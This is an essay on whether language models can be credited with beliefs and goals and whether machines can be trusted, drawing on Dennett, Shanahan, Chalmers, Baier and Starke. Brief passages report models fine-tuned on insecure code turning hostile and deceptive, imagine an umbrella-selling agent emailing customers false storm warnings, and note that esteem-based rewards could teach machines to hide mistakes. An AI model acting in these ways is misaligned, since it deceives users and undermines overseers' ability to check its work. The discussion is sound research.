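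One can also look inside the system, because opposite goals can produce the same behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only a pair of tens in his hand could beat. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and have judged from his confidence that he probably will.

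If Alice were a program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when she is likely to win or to lose. Her policy doesn't contain this information, so the code can help us distinguish between explanations that fit her behaviour equally well. But this works only if a variable called "probability of winning" holds an estimate of that probability. The parts of a brain or a trained neural network have no such labels, so a researcher has to work out what each part represents before inferring a goal from it.

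## Attributing beliefs and goals to language models

Dennett's first step is to treat the system as a rational agent, which assumes we can say what the system is. That is easy with a mouse or a chess computer and harder with a language model. The trained network is a fixed set of numbers that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The same network can do this for many conversations at once and present a different character in each, so saying that "the model" wants something could mean several things.

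### Four candidates for the agent

Suppose a hotel chain runs a booking assistant called Marta on a language model that rival chains also use. The chain gives the model instructions, hidden from guests, to be friendly and to recommend the chain's hotels. A guest mentions that she can't climb stairs and later asks for a room in Lisbon. Separate copies of the model search for rooms and check them against her budget. Our prediction depends on whether we treat the model, Marta, or one of the copies as the agent.

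| Treated as the agent | What we can attribute to it | What we predict |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | Beliefs that show in nearly all its conversations, such as that Lisbon is in Portugal | No search for Lisbon in Spain, but nothing about which chain it will recommend |
| This conversation | The belief that this guest can't climb stairs | A room on the ground floor or near a lift |
| Marta, the character | The desire to fill the chain's rooms | One of the chain's hotels, for this guest or any other |
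| The group of copies | The goal of finding a room within the budget | A cheaper room, even if the searching copy proposes a suite |

If the guest persuades the model to play a blunt travel critic, the network and the conversation stay the same, but we should now expect complaints about the chain's hotels.

The computers that run the model are a poor fifth candidate because one processor can handle several conversations at once, and successive messages in one conversation may go to New York, Texas and California (Beckmann and Butlin, *Where is the Mind?*, 2026). *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares a conversation to an online shopping cart, which customers can use reliably even though it runs on machines around the world.

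The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a thread, a sequence of runs in which each run takes over the conversation record from the one before. The thread continues even if the company switches to a different network mid-conversation.

Beckmann and Butlin think that switching to another network partway through a text brings in a new subject. In an experiment they cite, researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming line. Before Claude had written any of the second line, its internal activity represented the word "rabbit", and the line then ended in "rabbit". A network stores intermediate results for each token it has processed, and these carried the plan forward. If another network took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the words but not the stored results. It would have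 to work out its own plan and might end the line with "habit", so a prediction based on the intention to write "rabbit" would fail. When the same network moves to another machine, it rebuilds nearly the same results from the transcript, so the prediction still holds.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation except the transcript and the network's weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that far more than the transcript connects one step to the next. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction made at the 101st token can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier tokens. This shows how much information passes between the steps, but not whether they belong to one mind. In the blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Congdon points out that two companies' models could take turns producing the tokens of a single text. He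 hasn't tried it, but he expects the text would still make sense, which suggests that coherent text doesn't prove that a single subject wrote it.

Someone who only wants to predict can attribute beliefs and goals to whichever subject suits the question. They can predict a claim about Portugal without considering Marta's desires, but they need the conversation to predict the ground-floor room.

### Shanahan on "knows" and "believes"

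In 2022 Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, urged caution about saying that language models know or believe things. He saw no problem with saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, because nobody who says this goes on to treat the watch as a person. But he worried that language models behave so much like people that users forget this is a loose way of speaking.

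A language model asked to complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was" will probably produce "Neil Armstrong". It will probably produce "the Shire" if asked where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. The network finds likely next words in both cases, even though the first answer is a fact about the world and the second is a fact about a novel. Shanahan therefore accepted that a bare network contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but denied that it really knows anything.

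In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says his earlier paper asked when the word "belief" is appropriate, and rejects some readers' conclusion that a system built on next-word prediction could never have beliefs. He thinks the word was originally used for situations in which someone finds something out and then acts differently. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't. The word fits better as engineers add cameras, web access, the ability to run code, or a robot body. By this standard, an AI agent that runs a program to find out whether it works is closer to having beliefs than a chatbot that only talks.

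### Role play and twenty questions

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed that we treat a chatbot as playing a part. Its hidden instructions describe a character, such as a helpful assistant, and the network continues the text as that character might. We can then attribute beliefs and goals to the character without attributing them to the network. They prefer to compare the network to an improvising actor, because no single character is fixed in advance. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out.

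Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. Suppose the chatbot says that the object is not alive, is found in a kitchen and uses electricity. The person gives up and asks what it was, and the chatbot answers "a toaster". If the person regenerates that last answer, the chatbot may say "a kettle", which fits the earlier answers equally well. A player who had chosen a toaster at the start would not change the answer. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot never fixed on an object and only kept its answers consistent with one another.

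*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) turns this example into a measurement. The researchers tell a model to think of a whole number from 1 to *n* without revealing it. They then ask whether it is one particular number, and run separate trials for every number in the range. If the model always fixes on a number and answers truthfully, then

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to *n*) = 1

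because it has chosen exactly one number in each trial. With ten numbers, a model that says yes to each of them 2 per cent of the time gets a total of 0.2, so it must usually have either chosen nothing or answered falsely. The researchers tested 17 models and report that models fail to keep a hidden choice. A total of 1 would not prove the opposite, though, since a model that chose nothing and said yes to every number a tenth of the time would get the same total.

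*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* uses a stricter version of twenty questions. The 2026 study gives the model a list of words and their attributes, so each question has a correct answer once the model has chosen a word.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) reports a game in which the user asked Gemini 3 about its secret word. The reply included a statement that the model had no hidden memory in which to keep one, followed by an offer to "lock in" a word mentally, such as RHYTHM or SYSTEM. The statement is weak evidence by itself, because the model generated it in the same way as its moves in the game. But the offer contradicts the statement, and is what someone playing the part of a hangman player would say.

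These games show that we can't safely predict a chatbot's answers from a hidden choice just because it reports having made one. Language models can still commit themselves internally, since the plan to write "rabbit" existed before the line and helped to produce it. One plausible difference is that the network needed a rhyme to write the next few words well, but didn't need a particular object to reply that it had thought of one. As an easy remedy, Shanahan and colleagues mention letting the program write the object down where the user can't see it. A model that writes private notes before answering could do this if the system keeps the notes for later turns.

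The role-play account makes its own predictions about false statements. Suppose a model finished training before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and tells a user that France are the champions. It is playing someone who is trying to be truthful but has outdated information, so it should name France again each time the user regenerates the answer. A model that is making things up should give a different answer each time. A model playing a dishonest car dealer may also be consistent with one buyer, but it should lie about the mileage only to a buyer who doesn't know it. A user can expose the lie by playing both buyers in separate conversations.

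A model that plays a thief can still steal real money if it has access to a bank account, and Shanahan and colleagues did not intend their view to be reassuring. They were writing about networks before developers train them further to act as assistants, and they admitted that this training might weaken the distinction between the network and its characters.

### Finding characters inside the network

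Later experiments suggest that some characters are more stable than an improvised part. Beckmann and Butlin describe work in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to up to half of a set of questions unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code gave none. In a related experiment, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. When asked whom it would invite to dinner, the model named Hitler.

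Nobody could have predicted the dinner guest from the deletion command alone, but it is easy to predict if we suppose that the training produced a malicious character. Applying the intentional stance to this character gives a short description of very different outputs.

Researchers then looked for the character in the network's internal activity by comparing the activity when a model was showing a trait with the activity when it was suppressing that trait. The difference gave them a direction associated with the trait. Adding activity along the "evil" direction made the model malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the malice. Because the researchers changed the activity themselves, the result is evidence of causation, not just correlation.

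In 2026, Lu and colleagues asked three models to answer questions as each of 275 characters, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the internal activity for each character. A model's internal state has thousands of dimensions, but capturing 70 per cent of the differences between the characters took only 4 dimensions in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the most important dimension separated assistant-like roles, such as teacher and librarian, from ghosts and demons. This is roughly what Dennett meant by a real pattern, though here the pattern is in the models' internal activity as well as their behaviour.

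Evidence from inside models also helps us choose whether to attribute beliefs and goals to the network or to the character it plays. Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much the model favours a task. When the model played its normal assistant character, activity along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When it played an evil character, activity was high for phishing. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that the direction separating statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false also depends on the character. If the network had its own opinions and the character only changed how it expressed them, we would not expect these changes. The results therefore favour attributing such preferences and beliefs to the character. However, they come from models whose internals researchers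 can examine, which are mostly smaller than the leading ones, and a direction that tracks a preference may still lack other features of wanting something.

### Consistent preferences and real effort

A single character can still be too inconsistent for the stance to work. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested models for this inconsistency by asking which outcome they preferred in many pairs drawn from a list of 500. They then tried to assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the model usually chose the outcome with the higher number. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of numbers can fit all three choices. They found that larger models had fewer such cycles and that utilities fitted their choices better.

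There are 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 possible pairs, so 500 numbers that predict most of the choices are a much shorter description than a list of every choice. This supports attributing a stable pattern of preferences to those models when they answer those questions. It doesn't show that a model would act on the preferences, since choosing an outcome on a questionnaire doesn't require giving anything up.

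In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested language models on surveys of cultural values and found that the results were unstable when they changed how they presented the questions. People's answers also vary with wording, but if changing a survey's layout reverses a model's preference, that preference is useful only for predicting answers to surveys with the same layout. Before attributing a preference to a model, researchers therefore need to vary the wording and order of the options, and preferably also observe what the model does when carrying out a task.

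In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues examined how far models use their abilities towards a goal they have been given. A low score on a task doesn't show that a model left ability unused, because it may be unable to do better, so they tested the necessary skills separately. For example, a task might require a model to measure some blocks and then choose the best ones for a tower. If its measuring and choosing skills would together allow a score of 80, but it scores 60, it has left some of its ability unused. A weaker model that could reach only 50, and does, is more goal-directed in this sense despite its lower score.

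Researchers tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans. Most fell short of what their skills allowed. A model that used relatively more of its ability on one task tended to do so on others, and urging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. So knowing that a model had been given a goal wasn't enough to predict that it would do everything it could to achieve it. Developers have since replaced these models with ones trained much more heavily on long tasks, so the figures may no longer apply. The method is still useful for distinguishing a model that lacks the skill for a task from one that doesn't fully use it, which a user can't do from a poor result alone.

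### The interpretationist case

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Dennett defended a version of it in 1981. This view gives the quickest argument that language models have beliefs, because users already predict the models' answers by attributing beliefs and desires to them.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) adds an argument from new names. A model can invent a name for something and go on using it. Nobody had used the name for that thing before, so the model can't have copied the connection. This counts against the view that a model's words have meaning only because it repeats and rearranges what people wrote, as a library does. The paper argues that the easiest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to the thing. It offers this as a reason to be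 more confident that models have beliefs and intentions, but only for people who give interpretationism some credence. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* reasons in the opposite direction. It holds that words have meaning only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. It concludes that their outputs mean nothing, though readers can still learn truths from them.

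In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look beyond behaviour and ask whether language models have internal representations and dispositions to act. Philosophers disagree about whether an internal state must carry information about a thing, be caused by it, have a matching structure, or have been selected to represent it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy key conditions of all four theories. Researchers can, for example, read the positions of cities from some models' internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about dispositions to act less conclusive.

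Representing something is also not enough for believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that even minds with beliefs have other representations. A person can imagine a snake on a barstool without believing that it is there. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out tests that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for telling whether a representation in a language model is a belief. The representation should be accurate where we would expect the system to be right, cohere with the system's other beliefs, represent truth in the same way across subjects, and be used when the system produces its answers. Being able to read "true" or "false" from a network's activity is therefore not enough to show that the model has a belief. If changing that activity doesn't change what the model does, the model isn't using it as a belief.

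*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) keeps Dennett's method but treats success with the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it doesn't make them able to. This view helps with Block's conversation machine, which looks up every reply in a table. List can say that the machine's fluent conversation was good evidence that it had beliefs, and that we gave up that conclusion when we looked inside and found the table.

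Critics reply that a language model gives different answers to different people and merely produces statistically likely words. List answers, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that training rewards good prediction, and a system may predict text about travel or chess better if it has accurate internal states about places or positions. It could acquire such states without anyone intending it to have beliefs, so we have to check whether it has them. List also observes that people usually want to know why a machine did one thing rather than another, such as why a car drove on instead of stopping. An explanation in terms of the machine's information and goals answers that question, which a list of its calculations mostly fails to do.

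### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers offers a way to talk about a model's beliefs and desires without settling whether it really has them. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. Quasi-desires work the same way. Interpretationists define belief itself like this, but Chalmers does not claim that quasi-beliefs are beliefs. For example, an engineer can ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux, which affects the commands it will use. Quasi-beliefs are close to the "belief-analogues" that Dennett allowed in 1971.

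Chalmers admits that even simple machines can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon objects that if machines this simple have them, quasi-beliefs can't explain why talking to a modern language model feels different from talking to ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s. He also argues that a quasi-belief isn't much use if one instruction to play a villain can reverse it. Chalmers answers the general worry about instability by saying that a core of consistent behaviour is enough, and that we can decline to attribute quasi-beliefs where the behaviour is inconsistent.

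Congdon's villain is a problem mainly if we attribute the quasi-belief to the whole conversation. If we attribute it to the character, the assistant's quasi-beliefs haven't reversed, because a different character is now speaking. But this defence works only if we can tell when the character has changed without relying on failed predictions. Otherwise we could explain away any failed prediction by claiming that the character had changed. The internal directions for traits may provide an independent check, at least for the characters researchers have mapped.

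Users can also forget the prefix. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever observe that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA but lasts with a language model. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) answer in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that even a consistent conversation doesn't show that the attribution is correct. Better performance could just make the illusion stronger.

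### Goals that people set

Another objection grants that AI agents pursue goals but denies that the goals are theirs. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an AI agent to sell her umbrellas, and it sets itself the subgoal of finding out when it will rain. According to the objection, this subgoal has a point only because she wants to sell umbrellas, so saying that the agent wants to know the forecast attributes her purpose to it. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence but whose objectives and limits come from how people design and use it.

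This resembles the older argument that a machine's intentionality is borrowed. An interpretationist can reply that the origin of a goal doesn't affect the prediction. If the weather site is down, we expect the agent to try another one. We would expect the same of a shop assistant given the same order, and nobody thinks the assistant lacks goals just because the shopkeeper gave the order.

Her aim may not be enough to predict what the agent does. It might email every customer on file to warn of a storm that no forecast mentions. She never wanted that, so we can't predict it from her aim. We can predict it only by asking what the agent treats as success, which may be the number of umbrellas sold by any means.

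The critic can accept these predictions and still point out that the shop assistant took the job for her own reasons, such as the wages, and could refuse the order or resign. The agent has nothing comparable if its interest in umbrellas ends with the task. But training also guides the agent. It gave the assistant character a preference for creative writing over phishing, which affects which orders the model will carry out, whoever gives them. People shaped that preference too, though the person giving the order may know nothing about it.

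## From attributed intentions to trust in a machine

Attributing a desire to a machine can help us predict its behavior correctly and also make us trust it less. If a guest knows that Marta, a hotel chain's booking assistant, wants to fill the chain's rooms, the guest can predict what Marta will recommend and has good reason to get a second opinion. Philosophers asked what trust requires beyond good prediction well before anyone asked this about machines.

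### Disappointment and betrayal

Most of this literature starts from the distinction between trust and reliance that Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). We can feel betrayed when someone we trusted lets us down, but only disappointed when something we relied on fails. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier points out that if he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them without betraying anyone's trust.

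We can treat a person as a rational agent, correctly predict what he will do, and still only rely on him rather than trust him. A neighbour of Kant's, for example, could have predicted his day from his beliefs and desires without trusting him. *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Chen, 2021) says that trust also requires a normative expectation. Relying on a thing means expecting that it will work, but trusting a friend to do something also means thinking she ought to do it and holding her responsible if she fails. Most people only rely on their computers in this sense. They are annoyed when one fails to save a document, but it would be strange to resent it.

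Trust can be misplaced even when the prediction comes true. A man gives a friend a letter to post. She means to throw it away, forgets that she has it, and later posts it by mistake with her own letters. The letter arrives, as he expected, but she has still betrayed him, because his trust concerned her reasons as well as what she would do.

Trust is a state of mind in the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is whatever in the other party makes that trust appropriate. People sometimes misjudge trustworthiness, as when a gullible investor trusts a swindler or a nervous patient refuses a good surgeon. Evidence that people trust a machine therefore doesn't show that the machine is trustworthy.

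### The case for mere reliance

Sceptics about trust in machines argue as follows:

1. We can trust only something that has motives of the right kind, such as goodwill towards us.
2. Machines have no motives.
3. So we can rely on machines, but we cannot trust them.

Joshua Hatherley made this argument in 2020 about medical AI, such as systems that read scans or recommend treatments. He allowed for two kinds of motive, Baier's goodwill and what Russell Hardin called encapsulated interest. In the second, the other person has their own reasons to serve our interests, like a shopkeeper who wants us to come back. Hatherley denied that AI systems have either motive, and concluded that calling such a system trustworthy means only that it is reliable. Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt had called trust in medical AI a category error the year before. Thomas Metzinger sat on the European Union expert group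 that wrote guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019, then dismissed the idea of trustworthy AI in a newspaper as "conceptual nonsense". He also worried about ethics washing, in which talk of trustworthiness makes a product look more ethical than it is.

Georg Starke, Rik van den Brule, Bernice Elger and Pim Haselager answer these critics in *Intentional Machines* (2022). The article is also a chapter of Starke's doctoral thesis, *Trusting Black-Box Algorithms* (2022). They begin with the first premise, pointing out that people speak of trusting bridges, cars and local governments, and that researchers who study how people use computers have written about trust in machines for decades. This shows that the word is common, which Hatherley can accept. He claims that people who say they trust a bridge mean that they rely on it.

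Some philosophers define trust without requiring goodwill. Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò describe three layers of trust. Simple trust is a willingness to rely on something without thinking about it, and reflective trust comes after checking how reliable it is. In paradigmatic trust, which combines the two, someone stops checking because earlier checks turned out well. At least the first two can apply to a machine. Under Philip Nickel's more demanding definition, a doctor trusts a diagnostic system when she gives it the discretion to answer a medical question for her.

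These definitions describe real differences in how people use a machine, but a sceptic can accept all of them as kinds of reliance, so the disagreement is partly about the word "trust". In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, Starke, Gille and colleagues observed that disciplines share no definition of trust in AI, and brought together 18 experts from fields including computer science, medicine, ethics and philosophy. The panel settled on a list of questions to ask in each case, such as who the parties are and what makes the system trustworthy. This approach is sensible, but it leaves open whether a machine that lets a patient down has wronged the patient.

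Chen disputes the second premise. He argues that AI systems are products of human purposes, so they have at least the derived intentionality that a shopping list gets from its writer. He adds that a system with sensors and a history in the world might have simple intentional states of its own. But intentionality in this sense means only being about something. A thermometer reading is about a patient's fever, and a diagnostic system's internal states may likewise be about her lungs, without either device caring what happens to her. Showing that a system has such states is therefore not enough to show that it has motives, which is what the sceptic denied.

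Chen also argues that as we depend more on AI systems, we become more likely to feel betrayed when they fail. He concedes that vulnerability alone can't explain this, because people are vulnerable to tornadoes and don't resent them. He may well be right about how we will feel, but that wouldn't show that the feelings are justified, just as someone's anger at a vending machine doesn't show that the machine did something wrong.

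### Three questions about a medical machine

The most original idea in the reply from Starke and his co-authors is to divide trust into three parts. They start with someone who says, "I don't trust Billy with that chainsaw." If Billy is a curious four-year-old, the speaker doubts his competence and should take the saw away. If Billy is an angry forty-year-old lumberjack, the speaker doubts his intentions, not his competence, and should get away from him. Measuring only how much the speaker trusts Billy would miss this difference.

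They then match the parts of trust to Dennett's three stances.

| Stance | Question about the machine | What it assesses | What would count against the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Will it break down? | Reliability | It fails in the middle of an examination |
| Design | What does it do, and how often does it succeed? | Competence | It misses tumours that trained doctors find |
| Intentional | Why does it act like this? | Intentions | Its advice favours a company that stands to gain |

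Reliability here means freedom from malfunction. Starke and his co-authors imagine a system that helps doctors find adenomas (benign growths that can turn into cancer) during a colonoscopy. It gives the most accurate diagnoses available but often crashes during the procedure, so a doctor could trust its competence while distrusting its reliability.

Competence is how well a machine performs when nothing breaks. To judge a system that detects skin cancer, developers, doctors and patients would look at how often it raises a false alarm or misses a tumour, and compare its results with those of trained physicians. For a system that recommends cancer treatment, they would ask whether its advice follows current guidelines and how many patients treated on that advice are alive after five years.

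Most of the ethical problems that people raise about medical AI concern the system's intentions. Financial ties to a company that benefits from certain recommendations would undermine trust in those intentions, as would secrecy about how the system's makers developed it or a systematic bias against some group of patients. Explaining the machine's advice can help, because an explanation addresses why the machine recommended one thing and not another.

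Starke and his co-authors treat reliability, competence and intentions as the axes of a three-dimensional space, because a machine can do well on one and badly on another. They suggest that in medicine reliability and competence may have to come first, because hospitals wouldn't use a machine that kept breaking down or getting the diagnosis wrong, and regulators might not permit it. With people, intentions often come first. In a 1946 experiment by Solomon Asch, students' view of a person's intentions changed how they judged that person's intelligence. Asch gave them a list of the person's traits that included either "warm" or "cold", and they tended to see a warm, intelligent person as wise and a cold, intelligent one as sly.

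The match with Dennett's stances is rather loose. Starke and his co-authors count software glitches as failures of reliability, but an engineer must study the program to predict a glitch, which means taking the design stance. And a hospital can count a machine's mistakes without knowing anything about its design. Even so, the three questions are worth asking separately.

A chest X-ray system that the expert panel discussed shows what the third question adds to the second. It reports on normal scans without a radiologist and passes possibly abnormal ones to a doctor. In a test on about 10,000 scans from Finland, it had a sensitivity of 99.8 per cent and a specificity of 36.4 per cent. At those rates, of every 1,000 abnormal scans, it would pass 998 to a doctor and report 2 as normal. Of every 1,000 normal scans, it would clear 364 and send 636 to a doctor unnecessarily.

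These figures measure its competence but don't show why it is so cautious. One developer might choose a cautious setting because a missed tumour is much worse than an unneeded check. Another might choose the same setting because it also sells follow-up scans. The two machines would behave identically today, but if the price of follow-up scans fell, we would expect only the second developer to change the setting.

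### A key that makes people lock the door

In that example the intentions belong to the developers, and Starke and his co-authors largely accept this. They use "intentions" in a weak sense, in which a machine has intentions because of its place in a social setting with many different people, not because it develops them by itself. In the companion article *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, Starke and Ienca (2022) describe them more simply as intentions that the developers have put into the system, which may or may not suit the user.

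The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh distinguishes direct trust in a machine from indirect trust in the people behind it. Starke and his co-authors admit that indirect trust may amount to no more than reliance on the machine. To defend direct trust, they must show that the machine is an agent in its own right, at least to some extent. They take the argument from Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, who wrote about a door key once common in Berlin apartment buildings. After unlocking the front door, a tenant can't pull the key back out, but has to push it through the keyhole to the other side and lock the door again before removing it. Latour argued that the key does more than pass on the landlord's wish for a locked door, because without the key nobody could enforce it. He therefore called the key a social actor and an agent.

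If a key can be an agent, an AI system certainly can. But a definition of agency this broad no longer supports trust. A tenant who finds the street door open one night may be angry with the neighbour who filed down his key, or with the landlord who never replaced the lock, but won't feel betrayed by the key. A sceptic can accept Latour's use of the word "agent" and still point out that the first premise requires motives.

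The weak sense of intentions makes for a better forecast, and often that is what a hospital needs. Consider two systems that recommend cancer drugs and have equal success rates so far. The maker of one of them takes money from a drug company. A doctor who knows this should expect that system to choose the company's drug whenever two are almost equally good, and to be slow to drop it when worse results come in. She couldn't have got this from the success rates. But if a patient later finds out why he received that drug, he will feel betrayed by the maker, or by the doctor if she knew. Attributing an intention to the machine helped the doctor to anticipate the harm, while the betrayal still concerns people. (How far developers should answer for such a machine is a further question.)

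Dennett didn't think taking the intentional stance toward something was enough to make it morally accountable. He had a separate term, the "personal stance," for treating a system as an ethical being. Someone playing chess against a program can expect it to defend its queen without thinking it has a moral obligation to.

Still, the second premise may be too strong. If a language model's assistant character has preferences that affect which orders it carries out, it is not obvious that the system has no motives. A sceptic could instead make the narrower claim that nothing in the machine responds to the fact that someone is counting on it.

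Chen calls this trust-responsiveness. A trust-responsive person treats someone's reliance on her as a reason to prove reliable. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that this works partly because people want others to think well of them. Chen suggests giving machines something similar by including the esteem of users and well-informed third parties in the reward that a system learns to maximise. He prefers this to giving robots faces that people tend to trust, such as smiling or babyish ones, which would win trust without making the robots more trustworthy.

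His proposal has a similar weakness. Rewarding a machine for esteem encourages whatever raises esteem, which can include hiding mistakes as well as doing the job well. Pettit's mechanism has the same problem with people, but they usually have other reasons to be honest. To prevent the machine from hiding its mistakes, the developers would have to check its work without relying on anyone's opinion of it. They would then know from those checks how far to rely on the machine, so the sceptic would ask what trust had added.

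### Trust as a number

Programs also have to decide whether to depend on one another, and researchers have defined trust for them. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone proposed a four-part definition in 1998, in which one agent trusts a second to perform an action that serves a goal of the first. In their account, this trust is made up of beliefs. The first agent must believe that the second is able and willing to do the action, and that it will actually do it.

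The beliefs about ability and willingness call for different responses to failure. Suppose the delivery robot hands a cleaning robot a parcel for the laboratory, and the parcel doesn't arrive. If the cleaning robot's battery ran out, the belief about ability was wrong, and the delivery robot can try again once the other has recharged. If the cleaning robot put the parcel down because its own rounds take priority, the belief about willingness was wrong, and recharging won't help. McCarthy sorted the possible faults in his heating in much the same way.

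Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, turned trust into a quantity that an artificial agent can calculate and act on. The agent keeps a general level of trust *T* in each of the others, on a scale from −1 for complete distrust to just under 1. For a particular situation it also estimates how much it stands to gain (*U*), how important the matter is (*I*), how risky it is (*R*) and how competent the other agent is (*C*). Its trust in the other agent for this situation is

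trust = *U* × *I* × *T*

and it cooperates if that number is at least as high as a threshold:

threshold = *R* / (*C* + *T*) × *I*

More risk raises the threshold. Greater competence or general trust lowers it.

In Marsh's account, an agent's general trust in another depends on its past experience and its disposition. An optimist uses its best experience with the other agent, a pessimist uses its worst, and a realist can use the average. Suppose the delivery robot has dealt with the cleaning robot three times and recorded values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. For today's parcel, *U* is 0.8, *I* is 0.9, *R* is 0.4 and *C* is 0.7. If the delivery robot is a realist that uses the average, its general trust is 0.5. Its trust for this parcel is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the threshold is 0.4 / (0.7 + 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.30. Its trust is above the threshold, so it hands the parcel over.

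| Disposition | General trust | Trust for this parcel | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.40 | Keeps the parcel |
| Realist | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.30 | Hands it over |
| Optimist | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.24 | Hands it over |

If the parcel contains glass and the risk rises to 0.6, the realist's threshold goes up to 0.45, so the realist keeps the parcel. The optimist's threshold is then 0.36, so the optimist still hands it over.

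Importance multiplies both numbers in the formulas, so it cancels out of the comparison. The robot makes the same decision about an urgent blood sample as about a box of pens, unless it also gives the sample a higher risk or gain. The decision therefore depends mostly on whoever sets those values.

Marsh showed that a program can use his formalism by building a testbed of simple agents that ran on it. By Baier's standard, the robots are relying on each other rather than trusting each other. When the cleaning robot fails, the delivery robot lowers a number, whether the other robot was careless or unlucky. Castelfranchi and Falcone's division handles this case better because it records why the other agent failed. A programmer who gives a machine a belief about another agent's willingness has built a small part of the intentional stance into it.

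### Users who can't look inside

Most people who deal with a machine can neither inspect its code nor measure its error rate. This is the basis of a pragmatic argument for the intentional stance, which does not depend on trust in the demanding sense or on whether machines have minds. On this view, lay users have no other workable way to understand and predict a complicated machine, so designers should help them treat it as if it had intentions.

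A favourite example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. Few viewers could have checked by studying the program, but they could assume that AlphaGo wanted to win and ask what the move might achieve. The move turned out to be strong as the game went on.

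But the claim that lay users have no alternative to the intentional stance is too strong. The design stance doesn't require mathematics, since people use lifts and washing machines by knowing what the buttons are for. The pragmatists accept that this works better for a robot vacuum cleaner too, especially when it breaks. Their argument is more convincing for machines that talk or play games of strategy, where knowing what the machine is for leaves too many possibilities open. The argument's defenders want designers to make it easy for users to switch stances when the intentional one stops working.

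They also require that users know in advance that they are dealing with a machine. John Danaher's distinction between two kinds of deception helps show whether this is enough. A machine may show signs of an ability or feeling it lacks, or it may hide one it has, such as the ability to record its users. Danaher considers the second more dangerous. Marta's friendly manner is at worst the first kind, but the hidden instruction to recommend the chain's hotels is closer to the second. A guest who knows that Marta is a program, but supposes that its purpose is to find her the best room, will still predict the wrong recommendation. To use the intentional stance well, she also needs to know whose purposes the machine serves.

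In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby argue that the intentional stance attributes too much to machines and the design stance too little. They propose an intermediate stance for machines that people interact with socially, based on a distinction between two kinds of rationality. Instrumental rationality is choosing good means to a given end, while reflective rationality is choosing, comparing and revising the ends themselves. Someone who takes the AI-stance treats the machine as fully rational instrumentally but not at all rational reflectively.

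This suits many machines well. A route-finder may be so much better than its user at choosing roads that she follows it without question, though it doesn't assess whether she should make the trip. In people, Strasser and Wilby observe, the two kinds of expertise tend to go together. If we take the full intentional stance towards a computer, we may also start treating it as a moral agent, though it makes little sense to blame or forgive a computer. Strasser and Wilby hope the AI-stance will prevent this mistake while still letting people assign the computer a limited share of responsibility within the task.

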